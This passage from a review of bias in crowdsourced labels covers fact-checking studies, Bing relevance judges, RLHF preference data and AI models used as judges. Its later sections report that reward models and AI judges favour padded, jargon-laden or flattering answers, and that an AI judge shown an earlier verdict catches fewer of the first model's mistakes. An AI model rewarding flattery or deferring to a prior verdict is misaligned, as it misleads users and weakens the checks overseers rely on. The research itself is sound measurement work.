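Workers bring some biases to a task however it is presented. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, studied how workers' opinions affect their labels, which relates to the checklist's question 5, on confirmation bias. Workers judged whether statements were neutral or opinionated in their wording, and they were more likely to call a statement neutral when they agreed with it. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) summarizes the finding as strong opinions leading to biased labels.

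Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju had set out their method in an earlier workshop paper, *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. They chose ten disputed topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two statements on each side of every topic. Workers got a guideline with examples and labelled each statement "biased" or "neutral", or answered "I don't know". They then gave their own opinion on each topic. One statement described abortion as "the murder of a human baby embryo or fetus". The researchers expected people who want abortion to be illegal to label this neutral more often than others do, although the guideline concerned the wording and not the worker's opinion.

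Having equal numbers of statements on both sides is a strength that the viewpoint case study lacked. A worker who sees bias everywhere will see it on both sides, so a difference between the sides must come from something else.

In the workshop paper, Hube and colleagues also listed three remedies they might develop: balancing workers with different opinions, making workers aware of their bias, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. Balancing requires enough workers on both sides, and Hube and colleagues cite a study by Tae Yano and colleagues in which most of the workers were political moderates. Giving less weight to strongly biased workers would increase the moderates' influence further. Moderates in Yano's study perceived less bias in the statements than others did, so their idea of neutral would become the standard. Making workers aware of their bias is the cheapest remedy,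 but Kahneman and his co-authors doubted that awareness does much good. Reminding workers of their own opinion on the topic is more specific than a general warning, though, and may work better.

### A preregistered test on fact-checking

*The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), by Draws, La Barbera and five colleagues, is the study that most directly tests ideas from the checklist. The researchers began with older data in which 200 workers had judged the truth of political statements. They looked for patterns, used the checklist to interpret some of them as possible biases, and registered seven predictions before collecting new data.

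The new workers, all in the United States, judged statements by American and Australian politicians that professional fact-checkers had already rated. In all, 302 workers completed the task. The researchers converted all ratings to three levels, -1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true), and defined a worker's error as the worker's rating minus the fact-checkers'. The researchers were testing seven predictions, so they required a p-value below 0.007 instead of the usual 0.05.

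| Prediction | Checklist question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers overrate truthfulness | None | Supported (average error 0.33) |
| Workers overrate speakers they like | 2, affect heuristic | Supported (correlation 0.25) |
| Confident workers make larger errors | 10, overconfidence | Supported (correlation 0.20) |
| Workers favour statements they support, judged by party | 5, confirmation bias | No evidence (p = 0.112) |
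| Workers who trust politics make larger errors | None | No evidence (p = 0.020) |
| Workers who believe in science make smaller errors | None | Opposite result (p = 0.003) |
| Better reasoners make smaller errors | None | No evidence (p = 0.152) |

Each worker saw equal numbers of false, middling and true statements, so a perfect set of ratings would average 0. The workers' average was a third of a level higher, almost the same as in the older data (0.32). They may have been gullible, or the scale may have raised their ratings. It ran from "strong disagreement" to "strong agreement", and people in surveys tend to agree with whatever they read, a tendency that isn't among the twelve biases.

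Draws and colleagues tested the affect heuristic by comparing how much workers liked the speakers with the workers' errors, measured against fact-checkers' verdicts. This is a better test than the one "A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing" suggests for paella pans, which compares liking with the ratings themselves. The result could also come from workers who tick the high end of every scale, since they would seem both to like the speakers and to overrate their claims. Comparing each worker's ratings of liked and disliked speakers would help to separate the two explanations. Showing the speaker's name to only a random half of the workers would be better still, and would also test the researchers' advice to hide it. Either way, liking accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in errors, and confidence for about 4 per cent.

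The failure to find confirmation bias is weak evidence against it. The researchers used party as a stand-in for whether a worker supported a statement's aim, but a third of the statements came from Australian politicians, and most American workers are unlikely to have had strong feelings about them. An earlier study by La Barbera and colleagues had identified political background as the main bias in such work. Oddly, workers in the new study overrated statements from Australia's Labor party by 0.51 and those from its Liberal party by only 0.08. There were only about 30 statements from each party, so the difference may be due more to the particular statements than to workers' views of the parties.

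The result on belief in science also deserves caution, because it appeared only when the analysis took workers' other traits into account. On its own, belief in science had no considerable correlation with errors. Draws and colleagues nevertheless suggest that requesters consider giving priority to workers with moderate belief in science, confidence and political affiliation. Only the advice on confidence has much support in their data, since workers' own party made no significant difference to their errors.

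### The workers who left

Of the 2,742 people who took part, 2,065 (75 per cent) abandoned the task, 375 (14 per cent) failed a quality check, and 11 per cent completed it. Of those who abandoned it, 98 per cent left when they reached the first statement, after filling in the questionnaires.

Questions 9, 11 and 12 concern this kind of loss, though the study was not designed to find its cause. Workers may have found the task longer than they expected, or doubted that it was worth the $2 on offer. If the length was the problem, a clearer description would have saved many people some unpaid work, even if it produced no more completed tasks. The sunk cost fallacy might explain why those who had started rating statements carried on, but it might also be that the least willing workers had already left.

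Measuring biases probably led more workers to abandon the task. It had two more questionnaires and one more rating than the older version, and its abandonment rate was 18 per cent higher. Requesters who add questions to assess a bias may therefore lose workers and end up with an unusual group. In this case, the near-identical average error in the two data sets is somewhat reassuring. Draws and colleagues warn requesters not to add too many such questions, and suggest leaving out the reasoning test, which had no clear link to the quality of the labels.

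### Should requesters remove a bias or disclose it?

Roitero and Mizzaro, who also worked on the fact-checking study, join Demartini in proposing to manage bias rather than remove it by default. Whoever runs a system would identify the bias, measure it, store the measurement with the data and show it to users, who would then decide whether to adjust for it. Besides their image search for nurses, they give the example of a film service where 90 per cent of users share one taste and 10 per cent another. If the service cannot tell the two groups apart, recommending equal numbers of films for each taste would displease most people. They had not yet built or tested such a system for managing bias.

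In the older fact-checking data, workers tended to overrate the truthfulness of all statements, but those of their own party most, so they judged the other parties' statements more accurately. If workers overrate everything by 0.3, then add 0.1 for their own party and subtract 0.1 for the other, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2. Removing only the party bias makes both errors 0.3, which makes the labels for the other party worse. This is a good reason to measure the general tendency before correcting a particular one. The party pattern is doubtful, however, since the preregistered test didn't confirm it.

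Biases can cancel out in the total and still make individual labels less accurate. In Eickhoff's ambiguity test, about half of the documents were relevant. Workers labelled 58 per cent as relevant in the neutral design and 44 per cent when facts were missing, so the second total was slightly closer to the truth. But in the larger experiment, where about half of the facts were missing, accuracy was nine points lower than in the neutral design. The lower accuracy might not matter to someone who only wants to count the relevant documents, but it would matter to anyone using the labels to train a ranker.

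Draws et al. note that groupthink can help workers collaborate and so improve data. Showing workers vote counts made the data worse in Eickhoff's experiment, but those workers saw only how others had voted, without their reasons. In the workshop proceedings, Caifan Du recommends discussion between workers because they can learn from each other. A worker who changes a label after hearing a good reason is not following the crowd in a harmful way, so a requester who wants collaboration should probably let workers exchange reasons but hide the vote counts.

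Disclosure makes most sense where people can reasonably disagree. Workers may label toxic comments differently because they hold different opinions or because the item or the instructions are unclear, a distinction that *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* attributes to Aroyo and colleagues. When opinions differ, a record of who gave which label is useful, and removing the difference would hide a real disagreement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, including Gadiraju, invited crowd workers to reflect on how their social position shapes their labels, and treated the answers as part of the data.

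An anchored label does not reflect the worker's considered view, and people who later use the labels can correct for the anchor only if the requester recorded what each worker saw first. Bandwagon effects are even harder to correct because each vote depends on the ones before it. When the task page causes a bias, changing the page before labelling starts is usually simpler than correcting the labels afterwards.

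## Bias in labels collected for search engines and AI models

Eickhoff designed task pages to provoke biases. Thomas and colleagues looked for biases in hundreds of millions of labels that Microsoft had collected from hundreds of thousands of workers while improving its search engine Bing. Nearly all their results come from this routine work. The main exception was a test with a garish results page.

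### Bing's judges

The people who rated web documents for Bing used a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which Thomas and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 100. These raters earned an hourly wage, read tens of pages of guidelines, passed a qualifying test and faced regular audits. Less well-trained workers would probably show larger effects.

| What varied | Effect on the labels | Checklist question |
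|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | -3.79 to +2.71 points | None |
| Day of the week | -1.02 to +1.22 points | None |
| Time since the session began | +1.09 points per hour | 9, in part |
| Earlier encounters with the same site | +0.5 points each | 2, which mentions familiarity |
| First label of the session | After a first "perfect", 47% more "perfect" labels | 7 |
| Left-hand placement of a results page | About 2% more preference | 7, in part |
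| Number of different tasks in a day | 0.3% less accuracy per task | None |

The 47 per cent may include more than anchoring, since some judges are more generous than others. But if generosity were the whole explanation, the tenth label would match the first as often as the second does. Instead, matches became less frequent over about ten labels, until the first label had no visible influence. Thomas and colleagues ran this check in case some judges had received batches of uniformly good or bad results, but it also rules out constant habits as the whole explanation, which the checklist paper's own anchoring test could not do. A passing mood could still produce the same pattern by making neighbouring labels alike at any point in a session.

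Anchoring can also push ratings away from the first items judged. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk Scholer and colleagues in which judges who began with 20 high-quality documents rated the next ones lower than judges who began with low-quality ones. This is the same contrast effect as in the checklist's saucepan example. Thomas and colleagues suggest that judges' ratings move towards the first item's when the differences between items are hard to see, and away from it when they are obvious.

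The time of day is a bigger practical problem. Judges gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher ones in the morning and early afternoon, even with differences between the people working at each time taken into account. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If judges label the old version's results at night and the new version's at midday, the new version could seem better for that reason alone. This can easily happen by accident because companies often label an existing system's results first and add the new system's later.

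When judges compared two pages of search results side by side, the side each page appeared on also affected their choices. Microsoft showed experienced judges about 5,000 pairs, with each page five times on the left and five times on the right, and they preferred the left-hand page slightly more often. In the garish test, 1,000 untrained workers chose between a normal page and the same page on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32 per cent of the votes on the left and 21 per cent on the right. This gap would appear if 11 per cent of the workers always chose the left-hand page without really looking, which would be a lack of effort (question 1).

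The differences between individual judges were larger than any of these effects. After adjusting for session length, judges' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79 points, and the middle half of judges fell within a 13-point range. Strict judges distort a comparison between two search engines very little if they rate both equally often, but a smaller effect that applies to only one engine can distort it more.

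Thomas and colleagues call the checklist useful, endorse its advice to assess, mitigate and document biases, and add six recommendations:

- Release labelling jobs at the same time, especially for systems that will be compared.
- Have judges label some documents in more than one batch, to reveal differences between batches.
- Show each system equally often on the left and on the right.
- Mix search queries within a session to reduce anchoring, consider a cap on the number of documents per session or day, and limit task switching where possible.
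- Measure differences between judges and consider correcting for them.
- Measure and report all such effects, and whether the remedies worked.

The twelve questions concern the task, the items and what workers bring to them, so a requester could go through them all without thinking about the time of day, the weekday or how strict each judge is. Fatigue comes up only in the example for question 9. The notes to question 7 mention primacy effects, which might include left-side bias, but a requester could easily overlook it.

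### Choosing between two chatbot answers

AI developers collect another kind of label, called preference data. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If many raters share a bias, RLHF can pass it on to the chatbot.

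*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several biases that could affect raters, including giving too much weight to what they read first or last and favouring answers that fit their own beliefs. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds "prefix bias", where the opening of an answer counts for too much. Draws and colleagues do not discuss chatbots, so the following table only illustrates how their questions might apply.

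| Question | Possible problem | What a requester could measure or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-interest | Pay per comparison rewards quick choices | Record reading time and include pairs with a clear winner |
| 2. Affect | An answer flatters the worker or comes from a favourite company | Hide company names and test answers with and without flattery |
| 3. Bandwagon | The page shows earlier votes or a ranking | Hide them until after the vote |
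| 4. Salience | Headings, lists or emojis stand out | Show some pairs as plain text |
| 5. Confirmation | One answer agrees with the worker's opinion | Ask for that opinion after the vote and compare |
| 6. Availability | The prompt concerns a group with a familiar stereotype | Change the group and see whether the choice changes |
| 7. Anchoring | The first answer sets the standard for the second | Randomise the order and repeat some pairs in reverse |
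| 8. Halo | Smooth writing makes a wrong answer seem right | Ask about accuracy and style separately |
| 9. Sunk cost | Answers turn out longer than the worker expected | State the likely reading time and limit sessions |
| 10. Overconfidence | The worker cannot check code or medical advice | Offer "I can't tell" and send hard topics to experts |
| 11. Disaster neglect | Some prompts describe abuse or self-harm | Warn workers beforehand and let them skip prompts |
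| 12. Loss aversion | Workers fear rejection if they disagree with the majority | Publish the grounds for rejecting work |

Questions 4, 7 and 8 apply to almost any pair of answers. Question 3 does not matter if the page hides other people's votes, and question 12 does not apply to unpaid volunteers. A preference for long answers is harder to classify, because a long answer may stand out (question 4) or seem better informed than it is (question 8), but it may also contain more useful information. To test whether length itself sways workers, a requester could pad an answer without adding substance and see whether they like it better.

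### Do raters like padding and flattery?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran almost this test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, without citing the checklist. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, an AI model rewrote 100 answers to strengthen it and then rewrote the results to weaken it, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people compared the two versions of each answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on one large collection of preference data.

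People chose the longer version in 34 per cent of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 21 and 48 per cent. People chose versions with lists about as often as the reward models did. On average across the five features, a more pronounced feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (-0.12) and positively with the preference of a strong reward model (+0.36). The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases.

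Some of that conflict must come from the human side, because the three judges often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement rates that imply all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority. For vagueness, all three agreed on more than half of such pairs, but those judges were three of the paper's authors, because the topics required expertise.

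To find the source of the reward models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. When only one answer contained a list, raters preferred it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4 per cent of the time. These figures do not prove that raters were biased, since the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways. However, a reward model cannot easily distinguish the list from those other qualities, and may learn to reward the list itself. A requester who finds no strong bias in the raters may therefore still get a biased reward model.

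Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding to the data after collection. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models on the altered pairs as well. The models' average rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely dropped. Conflict fell most for vagueness and jargon, and rose slightly for flattery and lists. The checklist's advice on mitigation does not include this option.

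Larger collections rarely include such controlled pairs. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can put a question to two AI models, read the answers side by side and vote. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which should keep brand loyalty from influencing the vote. By 7 February 2026, the site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts, about 89 per cent of them in French, and more than 250,000 votes.

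Termignon and colleagues list many possible biases. Voters may favour long, confident or chatty answers, give too much weight to the opening, prefer the faster model, or vote without reading both answers carefully. The site probably also attracts people interested in AI, some of whom may ask short test questions instead of doing real tasks. For several of these biases, Termignon and colleagues cite other research, including work by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but not the checklist. They did not measure how much any of the biases affected the votes.

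This is still useful documentation, and because the data are public, others can test for some of the biases themselves, for example by checking how often the longer answer wins. They can't test for biases that depend on who the voters are or what they believe, because the site doesn't record this. Asking for such details might drive away volunteers, much as the extra questionnaires probably did in the fact-checking study by Draws and colleagues. The volunteers also know that their prompts may be published, which Termignon and colleagues think keeps many from asking about confidential or work-related matters. The checklist's question about the consequences of taking part therefore applies even without pay, though here people who understand the consequences hold back, which leaves gaps in the data.

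### Distressed and indifferent raters

The same person may also judge differently from one day to the next. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, first posted in July 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under lasting strain, for instance from reading about violence and abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. They present this as a hypothesis and propose a way to look for signs of it, but they report no data from human raters. They don't cite the checklist.

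Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a small shift in some raters' choices could affect a reward model's scores. In their example, raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a plainer one. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its overall share rises to 53 per cent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the extra 3 points. Reward models commonly convert two answers' scores, a and b, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^-(a - b)) that the first is preferred, so a 53 per cent share corresponds to a score gap of 0.12.

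Training the chatbot can increase this advantage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. However, nobody has measured how many raters are under strain or how much strain shifts their choices.

The pilot that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan would not settle this. They would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of an openly available model and measure how comforting the answers are. The pilot can test their measuring method, but not whether strained people affected the answers, because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in the tested model's training. They say that testing for such an effect would take data on individual raters or a controlled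 experiment. The closest evidence so far comes from the Bing study by Thomas and colleagues, in which judges' scores changed with the time of day and the length of the session. But those judges were rating web pages, and the study did not measure distress.

Another problem arises when raters have no real opinion for a bias to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a stable view, or make one up on the spot. In two existing data sets, they found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Dropping raters at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of the reversals.

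Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions, varying the wording and randomising the order. These checks would suit the chatbot task well, and repeating items is close to Microsoft's advice to label some documents twice. However, the checks are better at detecting unstable answers than stable biases, since a rater who always picks the longer answer, for example, will pass a repeat test.

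### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to rate or compare answers. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether seeing an earlier score influences the scores these models give. They do not cite the checklist. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt also said that the text was a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 4. The researchers made 192,000 calls to the models in total.

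Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in the third condition than in the first. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the score itself, because the attempt number appeared with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried only low scores, so their results don't show whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

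This may not be anchoring in the usual sense, where a lower earlier score would pull ratings down further. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text, a fairly reasonable inference since the prompt did not reveal that the scores were random. On a summary of another text, though, GPT-4.1's ratings did rise and fall with the earlier score.

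Even if the habit is reasonable, it is harmful when the second judgment is supposed to catch mistakes in the first. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed this with 441 messages that people had already labelled, taken from a company's compliance system. For the 222 messages that an older AI model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.62 per cent of the time without the old label in the prompt, but only 11.26 per cent with it. For the other 219, a false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent.

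A warning to ignore the earlier verdict prevented that loss of accuracy but did not reduce the drop when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Asking the model to reason step by step made that drop larger. The surest remedy is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt, as a requester would hide earlier votes from crowd workers. Question 3, on seeing other people's evaluations, fits this experiment at least as well as question 7, on anchoring.

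Questions 2, 4 and 8 also apply to AI models, if one asks what influences the model's verdict rather than what it likes. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three AI models judge their pairs, and the models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Questions 5, 6 and 10 plausibly apply too, because a model can have fixed assumptions, repeat stereotypes or rate an answer that it cannot check. Questions 9, 11 and 12 and the part of question 1 about bonuses do not apply, because they concern pay, reputation or abandoning the task.

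Biases are also easier to assess in AI judges. A requester can give a model the same text with and without a suspect detail in separate calls, whereas a person would remember the first version. But many calls to one model do not provide many independent opinions.
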